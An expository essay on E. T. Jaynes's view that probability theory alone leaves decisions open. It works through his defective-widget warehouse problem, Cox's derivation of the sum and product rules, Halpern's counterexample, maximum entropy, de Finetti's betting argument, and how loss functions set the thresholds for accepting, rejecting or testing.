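# What Probability Theory Alone Determines About Decisions

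## The basic terms of probability and decision

Probability theory is the mathematics of reasoning under uncertainty. It gives rules for assigning numbers to propositions and for revising those numbers as evidence comes in. Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among acts when it does not know for certain what each will lead to. Most theories of rational choice use both, and the two are easy to confuse, but even good probability estimates do not by themselves determine which act to choose. The physicist E. T. Jaynes thought that the rules of probability follow from a few requirements of consistent reasoning, and he was equally firm that those rules leave open what to do.

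The fourth chapter of Jaynes's *Probability Theory* (2003), which had circulated in draft as *Elementary Hypothesis Testing* (1995), poses a factory problem. Eleven machines make widgets. In ten of them, one widget in six is defective, and in the eleventh, one in three is. Each machine's widgets go into a separate unlabelled box, and the boxes are stored in a warehouse. Someone picks a box. The batch inside is "bad" if it came from the eleventh machine and "good" otherwise. An imaginary robot that reasons by fixed rules tests widgets from the box one at a time, and after each test it can accept the batch, reject it or test another widget.

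Problems of this kind were already standard in statistics. Birnbaum (1977) called industrial acceptance sampling a frequently cited paradigm for statistical decision theory. He pointed to versions by Neyman and Pearson in 1936 and by Wald in 1950, in which a lamp manufacturer tests a sample and must decide whether to put the batch on the market.

As the tests go on, the robot's probability for a bad batch rises and falls. At one level it should stop and reject the batch, and at another it should stop and accept it. Jaynes wrote that "nothing in probability theory per se" fixes these levels, because they depend on the consequences of a wrong decision and the cost of further tests. He returned to the remark in the book's thirteenth chapter, *Decision theory, historical background* (2003), writing that the levels depend on value judgments "as well as on probabilities", so probabilities are necessary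 but not sufficient to set them.

### Probability as an extension of logic

Jaynes earned his doctorate at Princeton in 1950, taught at Stanford until 1960, and spent the rest of his career at Washington University in St. Louis. He died in 1998 with the book unfinished, and his former student G. Larry Bretthorst edited it for publication. According to American Scientist's review of the book, *Honesty in Inference* (2004), the manuscript had by then been online for years and had a cult following.

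Jaynes's book treats "probability theory as extended logic". Deductive logic covers only cases where the premises guarantee the conclusion, and in most reasoning they don't. In his opening example, a policeman hears a burglar alarm at night and sees a masked man climb out through the broken window of a jewellery store with a bag of jewels. The policeman immediately concludes that the man is dishonest. The conclusion is a very good one, but he hasn't deduced it, because the man might own the store and be on his way home from a masquerade. Jaynes wanted rules for such conclusions, with a number from 0 to 1 for how plausible a proposition is given stated information. When every proposition is either certain or impossible, his rules reduce to ordinary deductive logic.

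On this view, a probability describes a state of information. Many twentieth-century statisticians instead defined it as a frequency, the share of trials in which an event would occur if the trials went on forever. In the warehouse example, a particular machine has already filled the box, so the batch is either bad or good, and this will not change from one moment to the next. When the robot assigns a probability of 1/11 to "this batch is bad", that probability describes what the robot knows about the box. A worker who remembered which machine had filled it would rightly assign a different probability. Jaynes still called such probabilities objective, in the sense that anyone with the same information who reasons by the same rules must arrive at them, regardless of their hopes or fears.

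Jaynes observed that a person's attitude to a proposition has many "coordinates": the person judges whether it is plausible, but also whether it is desirable, important, amusing or morally right. "The refractive index of water is less than 1.3" prompts very few of these judgments, while the news that your mother-in-law has wrecked your new car prompts many. The robot keeps only the first coordinate. When it has finished with the batch, its memory holds a number for how plausible it is that the batch is bad, but none for how much that would matter. Jaynes presented this as a design choice and hoped that others might try theories with more dimensions. Given this choice, his remark about the critical levels is hardly surprising, because the robot's calculation cannot produce information that was never put into it.

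### The rules, and one update

Write $P(A\mid X)$ for the probability of a proposition $A$ on background information $X$, which is everything the robot takes as given apart from the new data. Write $\bar A$ for "A is false" and $AB$ for "A and B are both true". Two rules, which Jaynes derived from his consistency requirements, carry the whole theory:

$$\text{Sum rule:}\quad P(A\mid X)+P(\bar A\mid X)=1$$

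$$\text{Product rule:}\quad P(AB\mid X)=P(A\mid X)\,P(B\mid AX)$$

From these follows a formula for the probability that at least one of two propositions is true, which Jaynes wrote as $A+B$:

$$P(A+B\mid X)=P(A\mid X)+P(B\mid X)-P(AB\mid X)$$

The product rule holds whether or not the events are independent, and this last formula holds whether or not they exclude each other, although the review in American Scientist describes the first as a rule for independent events and the second as a rule for mutually exclusive ones. Independence only lets one replace $P(B\mid AX)$ with $P(B\mid X)$, and exclusivity only makes the final term zero. This matters in the batch problem, because successive tests are *not* independent for someone who doesn't know which machine filled the box. Finding one defective widget makes it a little more likely that the box came from the bad machine, which raises the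 probability that the next widget is defective from about 0.182 to 0.194.

Now let $H$ be "the batch is bad" and $D$ the data. "$H$ and $D$" is the same proposition as "$D$ and $H$", so the product rule gives its probability in two ways. Setting the two equal and dividing by $P(D\mid X)$ gives Bayes' theorem:

$$P(H\mid DX)=P(H\mid X)\,\frac{P(D\mid HX)}{P(D\mid X)}$$

The term $P(H\mid X)$ is the prior probability, and $P(H\mid DX)$ is the posterior probability. The term $P(D\mid HX)$ is the likelihood when viewed as a function of the hypothesis with the data held fixed. "Prior" refers to whatever information one has chosen not to count as data. As Jaynes pointed out, that information need not come earlier in time than the data.

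Suppose the first widget is defective. The prior is 1/11, because there are eleven boxes and the robot has no reason to favour any of them. The likelihood is 1/3. The denominator is the overall probability of drawing a defective widget, from either kind of batch:

$$P(D\mid X)=\tfrac{1}{11}\cdot\tfrac13+\tfrac{10}{11}\cdot\tfrac16=\tfrac{2}{11}$$

$$P(H\mid DX)=\tfrac{1}{11}\cdot\frac{1/3}{2/11}=\tfrac16$$

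One defective widget has raised the probability of a bad batch from about 0.09 to about 0.17.

Odds are easier to work with for longer runs. Here they are the ratio of the probability that the batch is bad to the probability that it is good. The odds start at 1 to 10. Each defective widget doubles them, because a bad batch yields defective widgets twice as often, and each sound widget multiplies them by 4/5. This assumes the batch is so large that taking out a few widgets doesn't change its make-up. In one of Jaynes's examples, five of twelve tested widgets are defective, which raises the probability of a bad batch to about 0.4.

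Whether the robot should reject at 0.4 depends on its instructions as well as on the probability. Jaynes imagined telling it to reject as soon as the batch is more likely bad than good, to accept as soon as the batch is at least 95 per cent likely to be good, and otherwise to keep testing. The robot then accepts after three widgets if all are sound, and rejects after four if all are defective. If the threshold for accepting is 99 per cent instead, it needs eleven sound widgets in a row. The machines, the tests and Bayes' theorem are the same under both sets of instructions.

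The rules also don't supply the list of possibilities. They only distribute probability over the hypotheses that someone has written down. Suppose that the first eleven widgets are all defective. A robot that considers only two kinds of batch will assign a probability of more than 99 per cent to the kind in which one widget in three is defective, while a person watching would start to suspect that something else is wrong. Jaynes added a third hypothesis, that the machine has broken down and makes 99 per cent defective widgets, and gave it a prior probability of one in a million. After the eleven defective widgets, this hypothesis is more probable than not.

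### Acts, outcomes and utilities

In decision theory, a *state of nature* is a possible condition of the world that matters to the decision. Here the two states are that the batch is bad and that it is good. An *act* is an option open to the agent; Jaynes usually called it a decision. An *outcome* is the result of an act in a given state. A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. A *loss function* is a utility function with the sign reversed, so larger numbers mean worse outcomes.

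The word "utility" has misled people, because until the early twentieth century it usually meant a psychological quantity such as pleasure, and many writers still use it for welfare. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses it for the extent to which the agent wants an outcome to obtain, for whatever reason. In this sense, a soldier who chooses a painful death to save her comrades may be doing what has the highest utility for her. Outcomes then have to include everything the agent cares about. Schwarz describes a shopper, Emily, who is undecided between a red mug and a blue one, buys the red one more or less arbitrarily, and then turns down £1 to swap. No assignment of utilities makes sense of her choices if the outcomes are just "has the red mug" and "has the blue mug", but one can if the outcome of swapping includes "gives up a mug she already owns".

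This table for the batch uses invented numbers, with zero for a correct decision. In it, shipping a bad batch is six times as serious as scrapping a good one.

| | Batch is bad | Batch is good |
|---|---|---|
| **Accept** | customers get a bad batch: −12 | customers get a good batch: 0 |
| **Reject** | the factory scraps a bad batch: 0 | the factory scraps a good batch: −2 |

The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with their probabilities as weights. For acts that leave the state of nature as it is, this comes to

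$$EU(a)=\sum_s P(s\mid DX)\,U(a,s)$$

where $a$ is the act, $s$ runs over the states and $U(a,s)$ is the entry in the table. After one defective widget the probability of a bad batch is 1/6, so

$$EU(\text{accept})=\tfrac16(-12)+\tfrac56(0)=-2$$

$$EU(\text{reject})=\tfrac16(0)+\tfrac56(-2)\approx-1.67$$

Rejecting has the higher expected utility, even though the batch is five times as likely to be good as bad. Before the test, when the probability of a bad batch was 1/11, the expected utilities were about −1.09 for accepting and −1.82 for rejecting, so finding one defective widget reversed the order. If shipping a bad batch had a utility of −6 instead of −12, accepting would have an expected utility of −1 after the test and would still be the better act. If outcomes are measured as losses instead of utilities, the signs are reversed and the agent minimizes expected loss.

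The third option, testing again, doesn't fit into a two-by-two table because its consequences depend on the next widget, but the same numbers are enough to evaluate it. Suppose the robot has seen one defective widget and considers testing exactly one more before it decides. If the second widget is also defective, rejecting is better. If it is sound, the probability of a bad batch falls to about 0.14 and accepting becomes slightly better. Averaged over the two results, the expected utility of testing is about −1.61, compared with −1.67 for rejecting at once. One more test is therefore worth making only if it costs less than about 0.06 on the scale of the table. Probability theory doesn't determine the cost of further tests, which Jaynes mentioned, any more than it determines the −12.

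Jeffrey (1956) quoted an argument that even a scientist who only wants to know the truth must consider how serious a mistake would be, just as a factory does. According to the argument, evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on the seriousness of a mistake. Jeffrey replied that this assumes the scientist's job is to accept and reject hypotheses, which he disputed. His objection doesn't apply to the robot in the warehouse, because a batch has to be shipped or not.

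### What the batch decision needs

To get from the test results to an act, the robot used four inputs.

- *Probabilities.* These take in the list of states, the prior over them and the rates at which each machine makes defective widgets. Given those, Bayes' theorem does the rest.
- *Values.* These are the four entries in the table, along with the cost of a test.
- *A rule for combining the two.* Maximizing expected utility is one such rule. A very cautious inspector might instead pick the act whose worst outcome is least bad. In this table that is always "reject", even before any test, when expected utility favours accepting, and no run of sound widgets would ever change the inspector's mind.
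- *The effect of each act.* The table takes it for granted that accepting a box does nothing to the widgets inside it. If every accepted box went through a sorting line that removed the defective ones, −12 would be the wrong entry. The effect of an act also differs from what one could infer on hearing that it had happened. An "accepted" stamp on a box is some evidence that the batch is good, because the robot accepts good batches more often than bad ones, but stamping a box does not improve the widgets.

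## How Jaynes derives the rules of probability

The robot in the warehouse used a sum rule and a product rule, which this report has not yet justified. Textbooks usually state these rules as axioms. Jaynes argued that a robot must use them if it assigns numbers to uncertain propositions and reasons consistently with those numbers. The core of the proof comes from the physicist R. T. Cox, who published versions of it in 1946 and 1961. None of the proof's premises involve wishes, payoffs or acts.

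### The desiderata

Jaynes called his starting points "desiderata" because they set goals for the robot's design and don't assert that anything is true.

- *Real numbers.* The robot represents each degree of plausibility by a real number. A greater plausibility gets a greater number, and an infinitesimally greater plausibility gets an infinitesimally greater number.
- *Common sense.* The numbers move in the direction a sensible person would expect. Suppose that new information makes $A$ more plausible and leaves the plausibility of $B$ given $A$ as it was. Then "A and B" can't become less plausible, and "A is false" must.
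- *Consistency.* If the robot can reach a conclusion by several routes, every route gives the same result. The robot uses all the relevant evidence it has. And it gives equal plausibilities to equivalent states of knowledge.

Jaynes represented plausibilities by real numbers because the robot's brain has to store each one as some physical quantity, such as a voltage. To readers who thought that ranking propositions without numbers would be enough, he replied that theories built that way had turned out neither simpler nor more general. Using real numbers is still a strong requirement, because it makes every pair of propositions comparable. The robot must find "it will rain in Lima tomorrow" more plausible than "this batch is bad", less plausible, or equally plausible.

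The derivation of the two rules needs only one of the consistency requirements, that different routes to a conclusion must give the same result. Jaynes uses the requirement about equivalent states of knowledge later, to assign the robot's initial probabilities.

### The product rule

Write $A|C$, without a $P$, for the plausibility of $A$ given $C$ on whatever scale the robot happens to use. How plausible is it that $A$ and $B$ are both true? Jaynes split the judgment into two steps. The robot first judges whether $B$ is true and then, having accepted $B$, judges whether $A$ is. So the plausibility of "A and B" should be some function $F$ of those two judgments:

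$$(AB|C)=F[(B|C),\,(A|BC)]$$

No formula for $AB|C$ can use only $A|C$ and $B|C$. It is quite plausible that the next person you meet has blue eyes, quite plausible that this person has black hair, and reasonably plausible that both are true. It is also quite plausible that the person's left eye is blue, and quite plausible that the right eye is brown, but hardly anyone has one of each. The separate plausibilities can be the same in both cases, even though the plausibilities of the combinations differ. Jaynes cited Myron Tribus, who in 1969 went through all eleven ways of building $AB|C$ from two or more of the four available plausibilities. All of them gave absurd results in some extreme case, except the formula above and the same formula with $A$ and $B$ exchanged.

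The argument so far relies on common sense and on the easily missed assumption that the same function $F$ applies to all propositions, whatever their subject. Common sense also requires $F$ to increase when either input increases, except when the other input represents impossibility.

Now bring in a third proposition. The robot can work out "A and B and C" by grouping $B$ with $C$ first or by grouping $A$ with $B$ first. Let $x=C|D$, $y=B|CD$ and $z=A|BCD$. The two routes agree only if

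$$F(F(x,y),z)=F(x,F(y,z))$$

This is the associativity equation, and it rules out many ways of combining plausibilities, including averaging. With $x=0.2$, $y=0.6$ and $z=0.8$, averaging $x$ and $y$ first gives 0.6, but averaging $y$ and $z$ first gives 0.45. Multiplication satisfies the equation. Addition does too, but it is equivalent to multiplication on a different scale, just as adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. Cox proved that every acceptable solution is equivalent to multiplication in this way.

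His proof assumes that $F$ is smooth. Let $F_1$ and $F_2$ be its derivatives with respect to its first and second inputs, let $G=F_2/F_1$, and let $v=F(y,z)$. Differentiating the associativity equation with respect to $x$ and to $y$, and dividing one result by the other, gives the first equation below. Multiplying it by $G(y,z)$ gives the second.

$$G(x,v)\,F_1(y,z)=G(x,y)$$

$$G(x,v)\,F_2(y,z)=G(x,y)\,G(y,z)$$

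For fixed $x$, the left-hand sides are the derivatives of a single function with respect to $y$ and to $z$. Differentiating the first by $z$ must therefore give the same result as differentiating the second by $y$. The first doesn't depend on $z$ at all, so the product $G(x,y)\,G(y,z)$ can't depend on $y$. That forces $G$ into the form $rH(x)/H(y)$, with $r$ a constant and $H$ some function of one variable. Putting this back and integrating yields $w(v)=w(y)\,w(z)^r$, where $w$ is an increasing or decreasing function built from $H$. The associativity equation then allows only $r=1$:

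$$w(F(y,z))=w(y)\,w(z)$$

So there is a scale $w$ on which the robot multiplies, and on that scale

$$w(AB|C)=w(B|C)\,w(A|BC)$$

If $A$ is certain given $C$, "A and B" is as plausible as $B$, so multiplying by $w(A|C)$ must change nothing, which means certainty has the value 1. Impossibility has the value 0 or infinity. Jaynes chose 0, since taking reciprocals converts a scale that uses infinity into one that uses 0 without changing any conclusion.

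Jaynes assumes smoothness to simplify the derivation. According to him, the mathematician János Aczél solved the associativity equation without that assumption, in an eleven-page proof.

### The sum rule

For negation, Jaynes assumed that the value of "A is false" depends only on the value of "A is true", through some function $S$. Common sense requires $S$ to be continuous and decreasing, with $S(0)=1$ and $S(1)=0$. Many curves meet these conditions, including the straight line $S(x)=1-x$ and the quarter circle $S(x)=\sqrt{1-x^2}$.

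The product rule narrows them down. The robot can get the value of "A and B" by multiplying the value of $A$ by the value of $B$ given $A$, and it can get that second value by applying $S$ to the value of "B is false" given $A$. Hence

$$w(AB|C)=w(A|C)\;S\!\left[\frac{w(A\bar B|C)}{w(A|C)}\right]$$

Exchanging $A$ and $B$ leaves the left side as it was, so it must leave the right side unchanged too. Jaynes applied this to cases where "B is false" implies $A$. With $x=w(A|C)$ and $y=w(B|C)$, the condition becomes

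$$x\,S\!\left(\frac{S(y)}{x}\right)=y\,S\!\left(\frac{S(x)}{y}\right)$$

With $y=1$ this reduces to $S(S(x))=x$, so denying a proposition twice gets the robot back to where it began. The full equation demands much more. By studying it close to the edge of the range where it applies, Jaynes turned it into a differential equation whose only solutions are

$$S(x)=(1-x^m)^{1/m}$$

for some positive number $m$. The line has $m=1$ and the quarter circle has $m=2$. The choice doesn't matter. A robot on the quarter circle that gives $A$ the value 0.6 gives "A is false" the value 0.8, and the squares, 0.36 and 0.64, add up to 1. Raising every value to the power $m$ also leaves the product rule intact. So define $p=w^m$, and whatever scale the robot began with, $p$ obeys

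$$p(A|B)+p(\bar A|B)=1$$

Jaynes did not call $p$ "probability" until he had also shown, with the principle of indifference described below, how information can fix its numerical value. He compared choosing $p$ to choosing the Kelvin scale, because other temperature scales are just as correct but the laws of heat are simplest in kelvins.

Of the assumptions so far, the one behind $S$ seems the easiest to deny. In Glenn Shafer's theory of belief functions, how strongly the evidence supports $A$ doesn't determine how strongly it supports "$A$ is false". For example, if a witness of doubtful reliability reports that the batch is bad, the report may give some support to "bad" and none to "good". Someone who finds that natural has rejected a premise of the theorem and needn't accept its conclusion.

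### Halpern's counterexample

The derivations also assume that $x$, $y$ and $z$ can take any value in their range, which isn't among the desiderata. Jaynes stated this assumption in his argument for the sum rule, where he wrote that a proposition in the proof is arbitrary and that choosing it suitably can give every value from 0 to 1. In his argument for the product rule, he made the assumption without stating it when he took derivatives.

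A small problem doesn't supply all those values. Suppose there are three machines instead of eleven, and the only uncertainty is which one filled the box. For $x$, $y$ and $z$ all to lie strictly between impossibility and certainty, $D$ must leave open at least four possibilities, "C and D" at least three, and so on down to one. Three machines give only three possibilities, so the associativity equation constrains $F$ only in trivial cases, where something is already certain or impossible.

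Halpern (1999), in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, showed that Cox's theorem fails in finite domains. The counterexample suggests that Cox's assumptions aren't enough in infinite domains either. The LessWrong post *book club update chapter 2 of probability theory* traces the failure to the associativity equation, which requires infinitely many possible plausibility values, with at least one in every interval.

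The dispute that followed was mostly about what Cox had assumed. Snow (1998) answered an earlier version of the argument in *On the Correctness and Reasonableness of Cox's Theorem for Finite Domains*. Snow noted that Halpern had named an assumption that would defeat the counterexample, and wrote that Cox had made that assumption, so the counterexample did not apply to Cox's theorem. In a second paper, Halpern worked out several sets of assumptions under which a theorem like Cox's holds, though he thought them all rather strong.

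Part of the difficulty is that neither Cox nor Jaynes listed his exact assumptions in one place, as Van Horn (2004) observed in *Unofficial Errata and Commentary for E. T. Jaynes's Probability Theory*. Jaynes also credited Aczél with a proof of the sum-rule step that does not use derivatives. Van Horn found nothing like it in the book Jaynes cited, but he did find a similar result in a 1994 book by J. B. Paris, who stated every assumption. One of them is a density condition, which no finite domain meets. It requires that, for any three values of $x$, $y$ and $z$, the domain contain plausibilities arbitrarily close to all three.

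Van Horn's own reconstruction, published in 2003, replaces density within one domain with a requirement he called universality. The rules must work for every state of information a reasoner might be in, and together those states supply the missing values. This is much closer to what Jaynes wanted. His robot is meant for more than one warehouse, and it would be odd if it combined plausibilities with one function $F$ there and another at the racetrack. Even in the warehouse, someone can always toss a few coins beside the box, and propositions about the coins supply values that those about the machines lack.

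The reply works, but it changes what the theorem establishes. A reasoner that handles one small, closed problem by different rules has failed to use a method that would carry over to all other problems, but it hasn't necessarily contradicted itself. Jaynes claimed in his preface that, if real numbers represent plausibility, any conflicting rules must violate an elementary requirement of rationality or consistency. That is a little too strong. The rules are unique for someone who represents plausibility by single numbers, accepts that the value of a negation depends only on the value of the proposition negated, and wants one method for every problem. These are reasonable requirements, but "consistency" doesn't describe all of them well.

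There is no similar doubt that the rules are consistent with each other. Van Horn pointed out that the ordinary probability distributions in any undergraduate text on set-theoretic probability satisfy all the requirements at once. Jaynes, with Gödel's theorem in mind, had thought the question open.

### The prior and the principle of indifference

The sum and product rules relate probabilities to one another but don't supply the initial ones. Four propositions can be true or false in sixteen combinations, and once the robot has a probability for each combination, the rules fix the probability of all 65,536 propositions that can be built from the four. With less information, the rules give only limits. If $A$ has probability 0.5 and $B$ has probability 0.7, "A and B" can have any probability from 0.2 to 0.5.

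The warehouse robot began with a probability of 1/11 that the batch was bad, and one defective widget raised it to 1/6. The robot would also have obeyed the rules if it had begun with 1/2, in which case the same widget would have raised the probability to 2/3.

To set the starting probabilities, Jaynes required that equivalent states of knowledge get equal plausibilities. If someone swaps the labels on machines 1 and 2, the machine now called 2 is the one that used to be called 1, so the robot must give it the probability it gave machine 1 before, whatever the robot knows. But if the robot's information doesn't favour either machine, its situation after the swap is exactly like its situation before, labels included, so it must also give the machine now called 2 the probability it gave machine 2 before. Both requirements can hold only if the two machines have equal probabilities. Repeating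 the argument for all eleven machines gives each a probability of 1/11. Following Keynes, Jaynes called this the principle of indifference.

The argument is convincing for the eleven machines. The main objection is that a problem can often be described in several ways, and being indifferent under one description means not being indifferent under another. Suppose a new machine produces defective widgets at an unknown rate $r$ between 0 and 1. Spreading probability evenly over $r$ gives a probability of 1/2 that the rate is below one half. But we could equally well describe the machine by $r^2$, the chance that two widgets in a row are both defective. Spreading probability evenly over $r^2$ gives a probability of only 1/4 that the rate is below one half, since $r$ is below one half exactly when $r^2$ is below one quarter.

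Jaynes answered that one must define ignorance by stating which changes in the description of a problem would leave one's state of knowledge the same, and then look for a prior that those changes don't alter. For an unknown rate, his argument led to a density proportional to $1/[r(1-r)]$. This density is so concentrated near 0 and 1 that its integral is infinite, and it gives usable answers only after one has observed at least one defective and one sound widget. Van Horn's commentary on this case also discusses a different ignorance prior, proposed by Arnold Zellner. Since Jaynes and Zellner both wanted to represent ignorance about a single rate but arrived at different priors, it is hard to maintain that the state of knowledge determines the prior. It does so only where the information itself supplies the symmetry, as with the machines.

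### Maximum entropy

Some information breaks the symmetry between possibilities without giving their probabilities. In an example that Jaynes used in his lectures, someone throws a die many times and reports only that the average was 4.5. A fair die would give about 3.5. What probability should the robot give to each face on the next throw? If it takes 4.5 as the expected value of that throw, the six probabilities must satisfy two equations:

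$$\sum_{i=1}^{6}p_i=1,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{6}i\,p_i=4.5$$

Infinitely many sets of probabilities do. Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy selects the one with the greatest entropy, a measure of uncertainty that Claude Shannon introduced in his theory of communication:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

$H$ is zero when one face is certain and largest when all six are equally probable. Maximizing $H$ therefore spreads the robot's probability as evenly as the report allows. If there is no report, each face gets 1/6, as it does under the principle of indifference.

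With the average fixed, calculus shows that the probabilities must form a geometric series, with $p_i$ proportional to $q^i$. For an average of 4.5, $q$ is about 1.449, so each face is about 45 per cent more probable than the face one lower, and a six has a probability of about 0.35. The table compares this answer with two other distributions that have the same average.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Entropy |
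|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Maximum entropy** | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 | 1.614 |
| **Equal steps** | 0.024 | 0.081 | 0.138 | 0.195 | 0.252 | 0.310 | 1.595 |
| **Only four and five** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 |

A robot that chose the last row would be sure that a six never comes up, and nothing in the report supports that. The problem with the equal steps in the second row is less obvious. One objection comes from counting the orders in which a thousand throws can produce a given tally of ones, twos and so on. The logarithm of that count grows roughly as the number of throws times the entropy, and the tally in the first row can occur in more than ten million times as many orders as the tally in the second. Another objection is that equal steps come from minimizing the sum of the squared probabilities, and for a reported average of 5 the same formula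 gives a negative probability of throwing a one.

Friedman and Shimony raised the most damaging objection in 1971, and the die example illustrates it. Before the report, the robot gives "three or four" a probability of 1/3. After a report that the die's average is 4.5, maximum entropy lowers this to about 0.28, and a report of 2.5 lowers it by the same amount. A report of 3.5 leaves it at 1/3, and any other report lowers it. But the sum and product rules require the robot's present probability to equal the average of the probabilities it might hold after the report, weighted by how probable each report is. That average can equal 1/3 only if the robot was certain beforehand that the report would be 3.5.

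A defender can reply that the robot had no probability for the report. Its list of possibilities contained the six faces and nothing about averages, so it could not apply Bayes' theorem. This fits Jaynes's preface, where he recommends maximum entropy for the exploratory phase of a problem, when there is a list of outcomes but no model of what produces them. Once there is a model, he recommends Bayes' theorem, which will do better than maximum entropy if the model is true and probably worse if it is false.

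The reply avoids the contradiction, but it means that a little extra information can greatly change the principle's answer. Suppose the robot learns that the factory makes only two sorts of dice, fair ones and ones that land on four half the time and five the other half. The robot can now treat the reported average of 4.5 as ordinary evidence, and if the average comes from many throws, the die is almost certainly of the second sort. The probability of a six drops from 0.35 to nearly zero. Maximum entropy gives a sensible answer for someone who has no idea how dice might be biased, but most people who care about a particular die have some idea. Still, Jaynes regarded such principles as a research programme for turning information into probabilities, and he saw nothing comparable for loss functions.

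### De Finetti's bets

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti derived the same two rules much more briefly, using bets. The agent names a price at which it would either buy or sell a ticket that pays £100 if the batch is bad and nothing otherwise. Its probability for a bad batch is that price divided by £100. De Finetti required the prices to be *coherent*, which means that no set of bets at those prices guarantees the agent a loss.

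Suppose the agent prices the ticket on "bad" at £20 and the ticket on "good" at £70. A bookmaker can buy both for £90 and is sure to collect £100. If the prices added up to more than £100, the bookmaker would sell both tickets instead. The agent avoids a sure loss only if the prices add up to exactly £100, and this requirement is the sum rule.

The argument for the product rule uses a conditional bet, which the parties call off, returning the price, if its condition fails. Suppose each ticket pays £100 if its claim is true. On the robot's probabilities, a ticket on "the first widget is defective" should cost £18.18, and a ticket on "the second is defective", called off if the first is sound, should cost £19.44. Multiplying the probabilities gives a price of about £3.54 for a ticket on both being defective. If the agent prices that joint ticket at £3, the bookmaker buys it from the agent,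 sells the agent the conditional ticket, and sells the agent 0.1944 of a ticket on the first widget for about £3.54. If the first widget is sound, no ticket pays out and the bookmaker returns the £19.44 for the conditional ticket. If only the first is defective, the bookmaker keeps that £19.44 and pays out the same amount on the fractional ticket. If both are defective, the bookmaker still keeps the £19.44 and pays it out on the fractional ticket, and the £100 from the joint ticket covers the £100 due on the conditional one. In every case the bookmaker gains about 54p.

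De Finetti's argument doesn't need Cox's functional equations, and it works with three machines. But it assumes that the agent values money, since otherwise the agent has no reason to avoid a sure loss of it. It also assumes that the value of several bets together is the sum of their separate values, which is reasonable for pennies but not for someone's life savings. So de Finetti derives the rules of probability by assuming a small part of a utility function. Savage later removed the need for money by deriving probabilities from an agent's preferences among acts in general.

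Jaynes thought this was the wrong order because it based the principles of logic on the expectation of profit, which he found inelegant. His robot judges only the plausibility of propositions, so it has no profit to expect. His practical objection was that rules that protected a bettor from sure loss would still be useless for inference if they gave different answers when the same problem was solved in different ways. Rules that meet the consistency requirements also prevent sure loss. Jaynes wrote that he had long believed his views were close to de Finetti's, until he found that little more than "a loose philosophical agreement" remained.

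The disagreement between Jaynes and de Finetti that matters most for decisions is about priors. An agent that prices the tickets on a bad batch and a good batch at £50 each is coherent, even if it knows that only one machine in eleven is bad and has no idea which machine filled the box. De Finetti accepted this because he regarded a probability as one person's opinion, which only had to be coherent. Jaynes held that the agent had made a mistake, and that anyone with the same information should start with a probability of 1/11 that the batch is bad.

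## How a loss function turns probabilities into a decision

The warehouse robot can update its probability for a bad batch, but it has no rule for when to stop testing and ship the box. Jaynes gave such a rule only in his thirteenth chapter, *Decision theory, historical background*. He thought the delay did no harm, because the solution was so immediate and intuitive that the earlier chapters could do without a formal theory. The solution has seven steps, and the first four complete the inference.

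1. List the possible states of nature.
2. Assign them prior probabilities that represent the prior information.
3. Assign the probability of each possible test result in each state.
4. Apply Bayes' theorem to the data to get posterior probabilities.
5. List the possible acts.
6. Assign a loss to each act in each state.
7. Choose the act with the smallest expected loss.

The last step is the rule of maximizing expected utility with the signs reversed and the average taken over the posterior. Using the same posterior for every act assumes that the acts don't influence the state.

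*An Adaption of the Jaynes Decision Algorithm* (2007) reproduces a six-step version of the algorithm from an earlier manuscript by Jaynes. In that manuscript, he told the reader to choose the prior by maximum entropy and described the loss function as what "tells what you want to accomplish".

### The threshold for the batch

Suppose that accepting a bad batch has a loss of 10, rejecting a good one has a loss of 1, and a correct decision has a loss of 0. If the batch is bad with probability $p$, accepting has an expected loss of $10p$ and rejecting has an expected loss of $1-p$. To minimize expected loss, the robot should reject when $10p>1-p$, or $p>1/11$. If accepting a bad batch has a loss of only 2, the condition becomes $2p>1-p$ and the threshold rises to 1/3. In general, if accepting a bad batch has a loss of $b$ and rejecting a good one has a loss of $c$, the threshold is $c/(b+c)$.

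When the probability that a batch is bad is 0.2, the two loss functions lead to opposite decisions. If the loss for accepting a bad batch is 10, accepting has an expected loss of 2 and rejecting has an expected loss of 0.8, so the robot rejects. If that loss is 2, accepting has an expected loss of only 0.4, so the robot accepts. The robot that rejects will scrap a good batch four times in five, but rejecting is still right because it has the lower expected loss. Jaynes opened the chapter with lines by Ambrose Bierce about judging an act by its outcome, in which a man whose act turned out badly replies that he didn't have the outcome to guide him.

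If both mistakes have a loss of 1, the threshold is 1/2 and the robot chooses the more probable state. This can differ from the state that the data favour. After one defective widget, the odds on a bad batch have doubled, so the data favour "bad", but "good" still has a probability of 5/6. Cressie (2022), in *Decisions, decisions, decisions in an uncertain environment*, made the same comparison for a choice between models. Choosing the model that the data favour also minimizes expected loss when all mistakes are equally serious and all models are equally probable beforehand. Otherwise the two criteria can disagree, and Cressie preferred expected loss.

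The option of testing again brings in the two critical levels that Jaynes had left open. A test is worth something only if its result could change the decision. At $p=0.3$ with a loss of 10, a sound widget would lower the probability to about 0.26, which is still far above 1/11, so the robot would reject either way and one more test would be useless even if it were free. Closer to 1/11, a test can help. If the robot pays $t$ for one test, rejects after a defective widget and accepts after a sound one, its expected loss is

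$$t+\tfrac23\cdot10p+\tfrac16(1-p)$$

because a bad batch yields a sound widget two times in three and a good batch yields a defective one time in six. With $t=0.05$, this is lower than the expected loss of accepting at once when $p$ is above 0.062, and lower than that of rejecting at once when $p$ is below 0.104. So the robot should accept below 0.062, reject above 0.104 and test in between. If a test costs 0.1, the levels move together, to 0.076 and 0.098, and if it costs more than about 0.15, no test is worth making. With a loss of 2 for accepting a bad batch and a test cost of 0.05, the levels are 0.26 and 0.36.

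These figures allow for only one test. If the robot can make a second one at 0.05, the upper level rises from 0.104 to 0.117, because a sound first widget may leave the robot in the range where another test pays for itself. For any number of tests, let $V(p)$ be the smallest expected loss the robot can achieve from probability $p$. Then

$$V(p)=\min\{\,10p,\;\;1-p,\;\;t+P(\text{defective})\,V(p_D)+P(\text{sound})\,V(p_S)\,\}$$

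where $p_D$ and $p_S$ are the probabilities of a bad batch after a defective and a sound widget. The robot can set a maximum number of tests and work backwards from the last one.

### The same loss with more information

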